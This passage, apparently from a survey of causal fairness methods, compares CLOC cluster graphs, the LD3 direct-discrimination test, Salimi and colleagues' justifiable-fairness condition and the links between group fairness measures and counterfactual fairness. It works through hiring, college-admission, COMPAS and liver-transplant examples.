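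CLOC requires that the clusters don't form a cycle, and this requirement is easy to violate. In the Adult data, Chikahara puts education and native country in one cluster, and sex and race in another. If native country influences a person's recorded race, and race influences education, then each cluster has an arrow into the other.

Colliders also work differently between clusters. Suppose a fitness cluster contains a lifting score and a running score, sex affects only lifting, the training course affects only running, and neither score affects the other. Fitness is a collider in the cluster graph, sex → fitness ← training, but sex and training remain independent even when both scores are held fixed. If sex and training both affected lifting, they would become dependent when the scores were held fixed.

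The arrows alone therefore don't determine which clusters are independent. For three clusters in a row whose outer two have no edge between them, CLOC takes a set of clusters that makes the outer two independent and records which of these cases applies:

- The middle cluster belongs to the set, so the three form a chain or a fork.
- The middle cluster doesn't belong to the set, and holding it fixed as well makes the outer two dependent. This is an ordinary collider.
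- The middle cluster doesn't belong to the set, and holding it fixed as well makes no difference. The three could then have any of these shapes.

Additional marks show exceptions that arise from longer paths through the clusters.

Grouping 45 attributes into clusters of three reduces the number of pairs from 990 to 105, but the cluster graph is denser. In Chikahara's random graphs, each attribute has two neighbours on average, while a cluster of three has about five by a rough calculation. CLOC's worst-case running time is still exponential in the number of neighbours, so the time saved depends on there being few connections between clusters.

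Each test also involves more attributes, because holding two clusters fixed means holding six attributes fixed. This causes little difficulty with numerical data and the Fisher z-test, which Chikahara uses, but with categorical data it could split the records into very small groups.

In Chikahara's simulations with 45 variables, CLOC was faster and more accurate than running PC on the single variables and then grouping them. Chikahara warns that the comparison is not entirely fair, because grouping after PC can give the wrong cluster graph even if every test is correct.

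### From a cluster graph to a fair predictor

Chikahara's method aims for interventional fairness. Like the worst-case penalty of Li and colleagues, it considers every set of attributes that might be the right one to adjust for. It works as follows:

1. Put the sensitive attributes in one cluster and the admissible ones in another, and learn the cluster graph with CLOC.
2. List the sets of clusters that could be the direct causes of S. Each set contains every cluster with an arrow into S, and possibly some of those with an undirected edge to S. Two of the latter can be in the same set if they share an edge, or if a collider at S would leave no trace in the data (the third case above). Sets that would create a cycle are excluded.
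3. Check whether each set blocks all non-causal paths from S to the prediction. The direct causes are enough unless one of them appears in a mark for an exception, since holding that cluster fixed can open another path. In that case, follow the path outwards and add clusters until it is blocked.
4. If undirected edges make it impossible to tell whether a path is blocked, split the marked clusters into single attributes and learn the graph again. In the worst case, this ends with an ordinary CPDAG over all the attributes.
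5. Train the predictor with a penalty for the worst case over the remaining sets.

The penalty is

max over sets Z of Σ_a Σ_s distance² between P_Z(Ŷ | do(s), do(a)) and its average over all values of s

P_Z is the distribution after adjusting for Z. To estimate it, Chikahara weights each person by the inverse of the probability of their values of S and A given Z. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, as in the method of Zuo and colleagues.

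Apart from a constant factor, comparing each distribution with the average gives the same total as comparing every pair, much as one can compute a variance from distances to the mean instead of between pairs of points. Three binary sensitive attributes have eight combinations of values, so this takes eight comparisons instead of 28. The method also uses a smooth approximation of the maximum, which made training more stable.

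Like the earlier methods, this one assumes no hidden common causes. It also can't distinguish between attributes in the same cluster. An employer who puts the physical test and the hobbies in one cluster has to allow both or neither.

### How much the clusters help

Chikahara tested the method on random graphs of 15, 30 and 45 variables in clusters of three, using 20 datasets of 5,000 records for each graph size. The table shows the average unfairness on linear data, plus or minus the standard deviation across datasets.

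| Variables | Leaving out S | Zuo and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Chikahara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.071 ± 0.059 | 0.069 ± 0.031 | 0.069 ± 0.081 | 0.060 ± 0.054 |
| 30 | 0.062 ± 0.079 | 0.071 ± 0.011 | 0.072 ± 0.052 | 0.056 ± 0.052 |
| 45 | 0.046 ± 0.104 | 0.040 ± 0.011 | 0.052 ± 0.052 | 0.020 ± 0.036 |

With 15 and 30 variables, the differences could easily be due to chance. With 45 variables, the cluster method is about half as unfair as Zuo and colleagues' method, with about the same prediction error (0.669 against 0.671). This difference in unfairness is probably real, because the averages are a little more than two standard errors apart. The standard deviations overlap, but they measure variation between datasets rather than uncertainty in the averages.

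The cluster method's advantage seems to come from learning the graph more accurately. When Chikahara gave each method the true equivalence class for the 45 variables, unfairness fell to 0.018 for Zuo and colleagues' method, 0.010 for Li and colleagues' method and 0.013 for the cluster method. So there is little reason to use clusters if a reliable detailed graph is available.

The cluster method also did best on average when some attributes were admissible and when the graphs had twice as many edges. It did worse when Chikahara deliberately chose clusters that created a cycle. Its unfairness was then 0.072, 0.041 and 0.027 for the three sizes, compared with 0.071, 0.034 and 0.035 for a model without S. Its predictions were still more accurate than that model's, at least with 30 or 45 variables. But a user who doesn't know whether the clusters create a cycle can't count on the method to improve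 fairness.

The results on real data are harder to interpret. The table shows the average unfairness and the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Predictor | Adult AUC | Adult unfairness | German credit AUC | German credit unfairness | Open University AUC | Open University unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes | 0.874 | 0.030 | 0.762 | 0.173 | 0.697 | 0.061 |
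| Leaving out S | 0.805 | 0.018 | 0.695 | 0.101 | 0.654 | 0.004 |
| Zuo and colleagues | 0.812 | 0.015 | 0.756 | 0.082 | 0.641 | 0.005 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.764 | 0.015 | 0.750 | 0.151 | 0.639 | 0.003 |
| Chikahara | 0.829 | 0.014 | 0.760 | 0.065 | 0.660 | 0.001 |

Nobody knows the true causal graphs for these datasets. To measure unfairness, Chikahara adjusts for attributes according to graphs from three earlier papers. These graphs are based on domain knowledge or causal discovery, and if they are wrong, the unfairness scores may be wrong too.

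These datasets also barely test the use of clusters. In the Open University data, every attribute is its own cluster, so the cluster graph is an ordinary graph. In the German credit data, Chikahara groups only two features, the amount and duration of the loan. The better scores on these two datasets probably come more from the penalty or the training than from the coarser graph.

### Looking only for the direct causes of the decision

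An auditor who only wants to check for direct discrimination needs to know whether S has an arrow into Y, not the graph of all the attributes. Maasch and colleagues' method, LD3 (local discovery for direct discrimination), checks this by finding the direct causes of Y. Besides faithfulness, it mainly assumes that Y has no effects among the recorded attributes and that all of Y's direct causes are recorded.

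LD3 sorts the attributes in four steps:

1. Test each attribute against S and Y with nothing held fixed, then against Y with S held fixed and against S with Y held fixed. Discard the attribute if it is unrelated to both, or if it is related to Y only through S. If it is independent of S but becomes dependent once Y is held fixed, it influences the decision separately from S, so set it aside.
2. Test each remaining attribute against Y, holding fixed S and all the other attributes that have not been discarded. If the two are still dependent, the attribute is a direct cause.
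3. Test each attribute that was set aside against Y, holding fixed S, the direct causes from step 2 and the others that were set aside. Again, dependence means that it is a direct cause.
4. Test S against Y, holding fixed the direct causes from step 2. If they are still dependent, S has an arrow into Y.

In the hiring example, step 1 sets aside the training course because the course is unrelated to sex, but the course and sex both affect who gets hired. Step 2 identifies the test score and hobbies as direct causes, and step 3 adds the course.

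Step 4 then holds fixed the score and hobbies but not the course. This leaves the path S → A ← X → Y open, so LD3 reports direct discrimination where there is none. The hiring graph meets all of LD3's assumptions, so the flaw is in the algorithm as published. Holding fixed all the direct causes, including those from step 3, would fix it. Maasch and colleagues already do this when they estimate the size of the effect.

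Each attribute needs at most four tests in step 1 and one more in step 2 or 3, so the total is at most 5(p − 2) + 1, or 141 tests for 30 attributes and 491 for 100. PC needs many more because it has to search for a set that separates each pair. LD3 can skip this search because, if none of the recorded attributes is an effect of the decision Y, holding all of Y's direct causes fixed blocks every indirect path to Y at its last step.

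By the same reasoning, a single test of S against Y with every other attribute held fixed would be enough to detect direct discrimination. The extra tests in LD3 shorten the list of attributes to control for, which makes the estimate more precise. In Maasch and colleagues' linear simulation with 17 variables, controlling for everything instead of only the direct causes made the variance of the estimated effect eight to ten times as high. A policymaker can also use the shorter list to see which criteria appear to drive the decision.

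But some of LD3's tests use large conditioning sets. With 18 attributes, a test in step 2 can hold up to 16 of them fixed, which would split the records into 65,536 groups even if each attribute had only two values. The small number of tests is therefore most useful when the data are numerical and a linear test is appropriate. In a simulation with such data and 1,000 records, LD3 found 95% of the direct causes using 61 tests, while PC found 21% using about 1,334. With 250 records, LD3 found only 55%.

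### Measuring the direct effect

To measure direct discrimination, Maasch and colleagues use the weighted controlled direct effect:

Σ_m Σ_c [E(Y | s′, c, m) − E(Y | s, c, m)] P(c) P(m)

Here m stands for the mediators that directly cause Y, and c stands for the other attributes one needs to adjust for. The formula differs from the direct effect in the Standard Fairness Model only in its weights, which are P(m) instead of P(m | s, c). A nonzero value indicates a direct effect, but a value of zero doesn't rule one out, because opposite effects can cancel, as they may across the Berkeley departments.

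The formula separates confounders C from mediators M, but LD3 can't distinguish them. In practice, Maasch and colleagues control for all the direct causes together. For the lender, this gives ten points in favour of disabled applicants whether income is a confounder or a mediator.

Hidden common causes don't affect LD3 if they aren't direct causes of the decision. In the earlier example, the unrecorded mining area causes errors in methods that adjust for the causes of disability, but not in LD3, as long as the lender doesn't use the applicant's address in the decision.

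Omitting a direct cause of the outcome can make the estimated direct effect seriously wrong. Maasch and colleagues simulated data with a true direct effect of 1.25 and removed one variable at a time. Removing either of two confounders that directly affected the outcome raised the estimate, to 1.70 in one case and 1.72 in the other. Removing other direct causes barely changed the estimate, and removing variables that weren't direct causes left it at 1.25.

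Whether the records include every direct cause of a decision depends on who makes it. A company usually knows every input to its own model, but a hiring manager may be influenced by an interview that isn't in the records. If interviewers' impressions differ by sex, for whatever reason, LD3 will count the difference as a direct effect of sex.

### Criminal justice and liver transplants

Maasch and colleagues applied LD3 to 6,150 black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, with race as the sensitive attribute. They compared it with PC and with LDECC, an earlier local method that can need exponentially many tests. All three found a direct effect of race on the COMPAS risk score, which runs from 1 to 10. LD3 estimated this effect at between 0.66 and 0.70 points. LD3 also found at every significance threshold that juvenile offences directly affect the score, which matches the developer's description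 of the system. PC and LDECC never found this.

The developer's description also mentions other factors, and the data contain only seven attributes besides race and the score. Some of the apparent effect of race could therefore come from a factor that isn't in the data, as Maasch and colleagues acknowledge.

LD3 found an arrow from race to actual reoffending within two years at thresholds of 1% and 5%, but not at 0.5%. The estimated effect was much more stable; it was always less than one percentage point and never distinguishable from zero. With PC, the estimate was almost six percentage points at 0.5% and 1%, but 0.4 points at 5%. An auditor who uses LD3 should probably give more weight to the estimate than to whether the arrow is present.

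The second case study concerns whether sex affects who receives a liver transplant in the United States. The data cover 21,101 patients from 2017–2019 and 22,807 from 2020–2022, with 18 attributes. The table shows the number of tests and the running time on a laptop.

| Period and threshold | LD3 | LDECC | PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019, 1% | 75 tests, 0.10 s | 3,303 tests, 20 s | 35,943 tests, 237 s |
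| 2017–2019, 5% | 75 tests, 0.10 s | 3,188 tests, 20 s | 36,512 tests, 232 s |
| 2020–2022, 1% | 75 tests, 0.11 s | 6,959 tests, 47 s | 63,225 tests, 465 s |
| 2020–2022, 5% | 71 tests, 0.09 s | 69,926 tests, 520 s | 72,517 tests, 528 s |

The quality of LD3's results is a better reason to prefer it here than its speed, since even PC finished within nine minutes. LD3 always identified the patient's age, region, severity score and exception status as direct causes, and all four are criteria in the allocation policy. PC missed most of these and produced some impossible arrows, such as one from weight to sex.

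Even so, all three methods found a direct effect of sex. LD3 estimated it at 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points, compared with an unadjusted gap of 4.9 points. However, the women in the data are about 14 cm shorter than the men on average, and earlier research has linked height to women's lower access to transplants. Height was among LD3's input variables, but LD3 never classified it as a direct cause. If that was a mistake, part of the apparent effect of sex could be an effect of height.

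LD3 can rule out indirect discrimination if none of the direct causes it finds is related to S. Otherwise it can't measure indirect discrimination, because it doesn't identify which direct causes are mediators. This is less of a problem for sex. Sex has no recorded causes, so a direct cause related to it is probably a mediator, unless selection into the records produced the relationship. For the lender, LD3 could show that income directly affects approval, but not whether disability lowers income or low income leads to disability, so the auditor still wouldn't know the direction of the total effect.

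## Replacing the graph with a conditional independence condition

Every method so far needs at least part of the causal graph, even if only the direct causes of the decision. Salimi and colleagues instead ask the user to list the attributes through which sex is allowed to influence the decision. If the training data satisfy a certain conditional independence given these admissible attributes, a model trained on them is justifiably fair, meaning that sex has no effect on the predictions once we fix the admissible attributes, whichever other attributes we fix along with them.

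### From paths to training data

The user labels every attribute other than S and Y as admissible or inadmissible. Anything that nobody labels counts as inadmissible.

The derivation starts from the earlier path rule that a model is justifiably fair if every directed path from S to Ŷ passes through an admissible attribute. To see why the rule holds, take any set K that contains all the admissible attributes. Intervening to fix K deletes every arrow into K. This cuts every directed path from S to Ŷ, so changing S can no longer change Ŷ.

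The converse requires faithfulness. Suppose that some directed path from S to Ŷ avoids the admissible attributes. Take the shortest such path and fix every attribute that isn't on it. Only the path remains, and nothing that still varies influences S, so setting S is the same as observing it. Under faithfulness, S and Ŷ must then be dependent, which means that the model is unfair for this choice of K. (Strictly, the proof needs faithfulness to hold after the intervention as well as in the original data.)

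The second step replaces paths with the Markov boundary of Ŷ, the smallest set of attributes that makes all the others useless for predicting Ŷ. If the boundary contains only admissible attributes, the model is justifiably fair. With faithfulness this follows from the first step, because the boundary then includes every direct cause of Ŷ, and each directed path to Ŷ has to go through one of them. But Salimi and colleagues also prove it without faithfulness. Let Z be the direct causes of S and of the admissible attributes, leaving out any that are admissible themselves. Then

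P(ŷ | do(s), do(a)) = Σ_z P(ŷ | s, a, z) × w(z)

where the weights w(z) add up to one. If the Markov boundary lies within A, then s and z add nothing to what a tells us about Ŷ. The first factor is therefore P(ŷ | a), and we can take it out of the sum:

P(ŷ | do(s), do(a)) = P(ŷ | a)

The right-hand side doesn't contain s, so sex has no effect. The same argument works for every larger set K.

The last step moves from the predictions to the labels in the training data. It assumes a "reasonable" classifier, one for which P(Ŷ = 1 | inputs) ≈ P(Y = 1 | inputs) for every combination of inputs. Suppose that the data satisfy

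Y ⊥ {S, I} | A

Then P(Y = 1 | s, a, i) = P(Y = 1 | a), so a reasonable classifier gives nearly the same prediction to everyone with the same admissible attributes. The Markov boundary of Ŷ lies within A, and the model is justifiably fair. The theorem's condition has I instead of {S, I}, but Salimi and colleagues include S when they apply it, which is necessary if the model can use S as an input.

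The result is simpler than its proof suggests. If the condition holds, sex and the inadmissible attributes don't help predict past decisions once the admissible attributes are known, so a good model won't use them. But a developer whose data already satisfy the condition could just as well drop those attributes. The condition is more useful as a target for repairing data that violate it. Salimi and colleagues use it this way, adding and deleting training records until it holds.

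An analyst can check the condition by testing S given A, then the first inadmissible attribute given A and S, and so on, adding each attribute to the conditioning set after testing it. With 30 attributes this takes fewer than 30 tests, although the later tests condition on many attributes.

The condition fails in the hiring graph because hobbies influenced past decisions. If the employer had ignored hobbies, the condition would hold only if the training course were labelled admissible. An unlabelled course counts as inadmissible, and it helps to predict who was hired among people with equal test scores, so the data would fail the condition even though the course has nothing to do with sex. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a separate group for attributes that are irrelevant to the sensitive one.

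### What the guarantee assumes

The assumption of a reasonable classifier is stronger than it sounds. If the predicted probabilities are within ε of the true ones for every combination of inputs, sex can change a prediction by at most 2ε. However, many systems turn probabilities into yes-or-no decisions. Suppose that past employers hired 50% of applicants with a certain test score, regardless of sex. A model that estimates 51% for men and 49% for women is off by only one percentage point. But if the firm hires everyone above 50%, it will hire all the men with that score and none of the women.

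The model must also have all the admissible attributes. Suppose past decisions depended only on the physical test, but the developer leaves out the test score. Hobbies can then help predict hiring because they reveal sex, and sex is related to the score. The condition still holds in the full data, but the model will use hobbies. If a model has only some of the attributes, the analyst has to test the condition on those attributes.

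Every combination of attribute values must also be possible. If all the men passed a test and all the women failed it, sex adds no information once we know the result, so the condition would hold even if the employer had hired on sex alone. Salimi and colleagues mention this requirement, known as strict positivity, because it ensures that the Markov boundary is unique.

Hidden common causes matter much less here than for the methods that penalise unfairness across a set of graphs. If a model's predictions depend only on the admissible attributes, fixing those attributes determines the predictions, whatever caused the attributes.

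### Three conditions that are easy to confuse

Papers on causal fairness use at least three similar conditions. F stands for a feature that the model might use.

| Condition | What the analyst tests | Does it guarantee fairness without faithfulness? |
|---|---|---|
| Ŷ ⊥ S given A | The predictions of a finished model | No |
| Y ⊥ {S, I} given A | The labels in the training data | Yes, for a reasonable classifier |
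| F ⊥ S given A | A candidate feature | No |

The first is a standard group measure called conditional statistical parity. *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness* (Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2022) uses the first and the third, and assumes faithfulness throughout. Its definition of fairness is weaker than justifiable fairness because it fixes only the admissible attributes.

The second condition implies the first if the classifier is reasonable. The third also implies the first if the model uses only A and features that jointly satisfy the third condition. Neither implication works in reverse, and the second and third conditions don't imply each other. Hobbies that the employer ignored can satisfy the second and fail the third, because they still reveal sex. A personality test that has nothing to do with sex but influenced hiring satisfies the third, but it fails the second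 if nobody has labelled it admissible.

The label Y and the prediction Ŷ are especially easy to mix up. Zheng and colleagues say they use the two interchangeably, which is harmless as long as the classifier is reasonable. This becomes a problem when a developer trains a model to satisfy a fairness constraint, because the predictions are then meant to differ from the labels.

### The two colleges

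We can test for a sex gap within departments at the two invented colleges from the beginning, with department as the admissible attribute in both.

| | First department | Second department | Whole college |
|---|---|---|---|
| College I, men | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 32 of 100 |
| College I, women | 16 of 80 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 32 of 100 |
| College II, men | 10 of 10 (100%) | 40 of 90 (44%) | 50 of 100 |
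| College II, women | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 50 of 100 |

College I looks fair overall only because most applicants of each sex chose the department that was harder on them. In the simplest version of the example, the hobbies that decide admission match sex exactly. The effect of sex with the department fixed is then

P(admitted | do(man), do(first department)) = 0.8

P(admitted | do(woman), do(first department)) = 0.2

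So the college isn't justifiably fair. The condition on the labels fails too, as it should. For this college, Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019) state the condition in *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* as independence of admission from both sex and hobbies given department. It would hold if there were no arrow from hobbies to admission.

In College II, where qualifications replace hobbies, the graph has the arrows sex → department ← qualifications, department → admission and qualifications → admission. The only directed path from sex to admission goes through department, so the process is justifiably fair. If we fix the department by intervention, the admission rate is one half for both sexes.

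But because department is a collider, the data still show a sex gap within departments. The G-test gives G² ≈ 12.8 for the table, and a value this large would occur only about 0.2% of the time if admission were independent of sex within departments. The test correctly detects the dependence, so more records would only make the false alarm more convincing.

The condition is therefore sufficient for fairness but not necessary. If the college recorded qualifications and labelled them admissible, the data would meet the condition, because sex adds no information once we know both department and qualifications. Without that record, nobody could tell from the table whether the college was fair.

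Dropping everything except the admissible attribute has different effects in the two colleges. In College I, a model trained on department alone predicts 32% for everyone, which removes the discrimination. In College II, it predicts 83% for the first department and 36% for the second. The average prediction is about 60% for women and 40% for men, although the college admitted half of each group. The model is justifiably fair because the whole gap runs through department, but it creates that gap by using department as a stand-in for qualifications that aren't among its inputs.

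### When two influences cancel

Testing Ŷ ⊥ S | A can also pass an unfair model. Suppose an employer records each applicant's experience U, which is unrelated to sex, and a physical test score

A = S + U + e

where S is 1 for men and 0 for women, and e is luck on the day. U and e are independent standard normal variables. The model rates applicants by

Ŷ = U + S/2

so men get a bonus of half a point. Only the test score is admissible.

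Among applicants with score a, experience and luck must add up to a − s. They have the same variance, so on average experience accounts for half of that total. The mean rating is therefore

(a − s)/2 + s/2 = a/2

and the variance is 1/2 for both sexes. Men and women with equal scores have exactly the same distribution of ratings, so Ŷ ⊥ S | A holds. The women have half a point more experience on average, and the bonus for men cancels this out.

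If we instead set the score by intervention, it no longer carries information about experience, so U keeps its mean of zero and Ŷ is normal with mean s/2 and variance 1. Changing S from 0 to 1 while holding A fixed raises the rating by half a point, so the model is unfair.

Faithfulness rules this case out. No set of attributes d-separates S from Ŷ, because S has an arrow into Ŷ, so under faithfulness the two would be dependent given A. They are independent in the example only because the contribution of +1/2 along S → Ŷ cancels the contribution of −1/2 along S → A ← U → Ŷ, a path that opens when we condition on the score.

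The same example is also a counterexample to the third condition. If a feature such as an interviewer's rating equaled U + S/2, it would be independent of sex given the test score, so a developer might think it harmless and add it to the model.

The condition on the labels detects the problem without faithfulness. If past ratings followed the same rule, then Y = U + S/2, so sex and experience together determine Y exactly. Given the test score alone, Y still has a variance of 1/2, so Y is not independent of {S, U} given A. Labelling experience admissible wouldn't hide the bonus either, since the ratings of men and women with the same score and experience would still differ by half a point. But the analyst has to test S and U jointly, because testing S alone, given only the score, gives the same false pass as before.

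Exact cancellation would be a strange coincidence in data that nobody has adjusted, but *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) argues that violations of faithfulness arise naturally when people design predictors. The hiring example shows how. Suppose that past ratings were fair, with Y = U. Women with a given test score have more experience than men with the same score, so the ratings look biased against men. If a developer trains a linear model on sex, experience and test score, and requires Ŷ ⊥ S | A, then by my calculation the most accurate model that meets this requirement gives men a bonus of exactly half a point, an unfairness that the past ratings did not have.

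Effects that nearly cancel are a problem even if faithfulness holds. With a bonus of 0.4 instead of 0.5, men would appear to be rated 0.1 points lower than women with the same score, although the model favours them. A test on 1,000 applicants, half of them men, would detect this gap only about half the time.

Justifiable fairness also rules out some harmless cancellation. Kilbertus and colleagues build predictors that deliberately offset the influence of S. For example, if being a man adds two points to a rating of someone's hobbies, the model can subtract two points for men. Sex then has no effect when we fix only the admissible attributes. But if we also fix the hobby rating, the subtraction remains, so the model isn't justifiably fair.

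*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that no set of conditional independences bounds how many people would get the same outcome if their sensitive attribute were different. In its simplest example, the only variables are S and a yes-or-no outcome. If a college admits 32% of each sex, the share of applicants whose result doesn't depend on their sex could be anywhere from 36% to 100%. If it admits 50% of each, the range is zero to 100%.

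Fawkes and Evans also show that, among discrete models with the right independences, those in which nobody's outcome depends on S have measure zero, so a randomly chosen model would almost never be one of them. The usual defence of faithfulness is similar, since it relies on exact cancellations having measure zero. But people who assume faithfulness take an independence as evidence of a missing arrow, whereas Fawkes and Evans warn against inferring that individuals are unaffected. I think the source of the independence matters most. A missing arrow is a good explanation for an independence found in ordinary records, but a much weaker one if a developer trained the model to satisfy it.

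### Choosing the admissible attributes

The guarantee covers only the labels the user chose. Salimi and colleagues say that only users can make this choice, and Salimi, Howe and Suciu describe it in a follow-up paper as an expression of social norms and values.

Researchers disagree about which variables are admissible, even in standard datasets. For COMPAS, Salimi and colleagues treat age, prior convictions and the severity of the charge as admissible, while Binkytė and colleagues treat age as inadmissible. Galhotra and colleagues analyse a set of American medical records twice, once with only an arthritis diagnosis as admissible and once with mental health added. These choices can decide whether a model counts as fair, and no statistical test can show which choice is right.

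Labelling also requires causal knowledge. In the Adult data, Salimi and colleagues label marital status inadmissible and occupation admissible. They point out that the income column reports household income for married people, and the data contain more married men than married women. Part of the apparent link between sex and income therefore comes from how the survey recorded income. An analyst who didn't know this could easily label marital status differently. At Berkeley, department might be admissible if women chose freely where to apply, but probably not if staff had steered them away from some departments, even though the arrow from sex to department is the same in both cases.

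If an attribute is wrongly labelled admissible, the guarantee no longer covers discrimination through that attribute. In the hiring graph, an employer who labels the test score, hobbies and the training course all admissible will pass the fairness test, even though, in the earlier football example, sex would still change the hiring rate by 12 points through hobbies.

Wrongly labelling an attribute inadmissible is safer than wrongly labelling it admissible. If Y ⊥ {S, I} | A holds for a short list of admissible attributes, it also holds for any longer list that includes them, so a cautious user can leave doubtful attributes off. A simple test for a sex gap doesn't have this property. In College II, there is no gap with nothing held fixed, a gap with department held fixed, and no gap with both department and qualifications held fixed.

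Even a correct label allows a model to use the attribute in any way that helps to predict past decisions. Suppose an employer hired 60% of men and 10% of women and ignored a fitness test, which 80% of men and 20% of women passed. With equal numbers of each sex, a model trained only on the test result predicts a 50% chance of being hired for those who passed and 20% for those who failed. The average prediction is 44% for men and 26% for women. The model is justifiably fair by definition, but it rewards passing only because passing is a sign of being a man. An auditor could discover this by testing the labels against sex, since the employer hired 60% of the men who passed and only 10% of the women who passed. So it is worth including S in that audit test even when the model can't use it.

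### Is the condition really graph-free?

The condition can reasonably be called graph-free. Once the labels are in place, a successful test guarantees fairness without requiring any arrows, faithfulness, or the absence of hidden common causes. The guarantee holds under every graph in an equivalence class, so it doesn't matter which of them is correct. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021), which evaluates a range of fairness methods, describes the approach more cautiously, as not requiring the entire causal graph.

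The more cautious description seems better to me, mainly because the test doesn't show why the data fail it. The data fail because of discrimination in College I and because of a collider in College II. Telling these apart requires knowing how applicants choose departments, which is knowledge about the graph. The test also doesn't estimate the size of an unfair effect or identify the route it takes.

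Kilbertus and colleagues prove a more general limit. Even if we know which attributes are admissible, no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the data can always determine whether the best predictor is influenced by S through other routes. The proof uses two graphs that produce identical data:

- In the first, sex influences A, which influences Y. The best predictor is A.
- In the second, sex influences Y, which influences I, and A is exactly S + I. The best predictor adds up S and I.

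Both predictors give the same number for every person, but only the second uses sex directly.

This doesn't contradict the result of Salimi and colleagues, which assumes strict positivity. In both cases A equals S + I exactly, so many combinations of values are impossible and the assumption fails. A developer could distinguish the two predictors by checking which inputs the code reads. The theorem is a bigger problem for an outside auditor who sees only the predictions.

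If income is admissible, the lender from earlier sections doesn't need the graph to know that a model using only income is justifiably fair. This holds whether disability lowers income or low income leads to disability. But the lender still has to decide whether income should be admissible, and that may depend on which causes which. If disabled people earn less because employers discriminate against them, a regulator might not accept income as a legitimate reason to refuse them loans.

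## When group fairness measures can stand in for counterfactual fairness

Group fairness measures compare predictions and labels across groups, so an auditor can check them without a graph or a list of admissible attributes. The three best-known measures are all independence conditions:

- **Demographic parity**, Ŷ ⊥ S. The model gives a positive prediction to the same share of each group.
- **Equalized odds**, Ŷ ⊥ S | Y. Among people with the same label, the model gives a positive prediction to the same share of each group.
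- **Calibration**, Y ⊥ S | Ŷ. Among people with the same prediction, the label is equally common in each group.

If the label is more common in one group than in another, a model can't satisfy both equalized odds and calibration except in special cases, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains. An auditor therefore has to choose between them, and one way is to check which agrees with counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a person's prediction would be the same had their sensitive attribute been different.

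### Which measure fits which kind of data

Whether a group fairness measure can stand in for counterfactual fairness depends on why the sensitive attribute and the label are related in the data, according to *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023). In one of their examples, a tool predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and race affects which crimes the police record but not who commits them.

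Suppose half the defendants of each race are under 25, and in each group 40% of the younger defendants and 20% of the older ones reoffend. The police record 90% of reoffences by black defendants but only 60% of those by white defendants. A tool flags everyone under 25. Race doesn't affect age, so the tool is counterfactually fair.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all | 50% | 50% |
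| Flagged, among those with a recorded reoffence | 67% | 67% |
| Flagged, among those without one | 44% | 46% |
| Recorded reoffence, among those flagged | 36% | 24% |

The tool satisfies demographic parity, narrowly fails equalized odds and fails calibration by 12 points. A second tool gives each defendant the recorded reoffending rate for their age and race. It is calibrated by construction, but a black defendant under 25 scores 36% and would have scored 24% if white. An auditor who relied on calibration would reject the fair tool and approve the unfair one.

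In the graph behind this result, the only path between age and race is age → reoffending → record ← race, and the record blocks it because it is a collider. Age is therefore independent of race, but holding the record fixed opens the path.

Anthis and Veitch generalise this reasoning. Let N be the part of the features that S does not affect. A counterfactually fair predictor depends only on N, so they look at the paths that connect N, S and Y:

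- Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity if and only if there is no open path between N and S.
- It is equivalent to equalized odds if and only if every path between N and S is either blocked by a variable other than Y, or open and passes through Y.
- It is equivalent to calibration if and only if every path between Y and S is either blocked by a variable other than N, or open and passes through N.

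They apply the theorem to three common problems with data:

| Problem | Example | Relevant path | Matching measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Police record one group's crimes more often | N → true label → Y ← S | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | Sick people and richer people are more likely to have lab tests | N — Y → in the data ← S | Equalized odds |
| Selection on predictors | People choose a bank partly because of their finances and their group | Y ← N → in the data ← S | Calibration |

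In the last two rows, inclusion in the dataset is a collider. Everyone in the dataset has the same value for this variable, so the path through it is always open.

The theorem has three main assumptions, the first of which is faithfulness. The second is that S has no causes in the graph and shares no causes with other variables. The third is that the association between S and the label is "purely spurious", meaning that once we know S and N, the features give no further information about Y. The hiring graph violates the third assumption because sex affects the test score and the score affects past decisions.

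I also don't think the calibration result holds for yes-or-no decisions, although the theorem includes them. Suppose a bank approves borrowers with middling finances, who repay 80% of the time, and borrowers with good finances, who repay 95% of the time. If 80% of the approved men have middling finances and 80% of the approved women have good ones, then 83% of the men and 92% of the women repay. The decisions therefore aren't calibrated, even though they use only finances, which S doesn't affect here. A score that gives each borrower the repayment rate for their finances avoids this problem.

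Anthis and Veitch tested the theorem on the Adult data with an artificial sensitive attribute, adding each of the three problems in turn. For their counterfactually fair predictor, the matching measure was always within half a percentage point of zero, while the other two were 8 to 82 points away. These results confirm the algebra, but they don't show that any real dataset has just one of these problems.

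The same experiment suggests that fairness need not reduce accuracy. With measurement error, the fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (77.0% against 82.8%) but more accurate on the original data (82.0% against 80.3%). Under either kind of selection, the best counterfactually fair predictor is provably also the most accurate one in the population without selection. For selection on the label, this result also requires the label to be equally common in both populations.

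They build their fair predictor by training an ordinary model on the features and S, then averaging its predictions over both values of S. This relies on the third assumption. In the hiring example, averaging would not remove the influence of sex on the test score. The averaged predictor would still pass the check in *CAFP* (2026), which changes the recorded sensitive attribute and keeps all other features the same.

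### How much the auditor has to know

Choosing a measure takes less knowledge than drawing a full graph. The auditor of the reoffending tool needs to know that policing distorts the labels, but not how education, employment and housing affect each other.

However, a dataset can have more than one problem. Suppose the police record one group's crimes more often, and both race and having a recorded crime affect who enters the dataset. The path rules then imply that none of the three measures matches counterfactual fairness, because race and age are dependent in the dataset, both overall and given the label, and race still affects the label directly. Arrest data could plausibly have both problems.

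### Is counterfactual fairness basically demographic parity?

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) make a much broader claim, which doesn't depend on the type of data. They argue for it in two steps.

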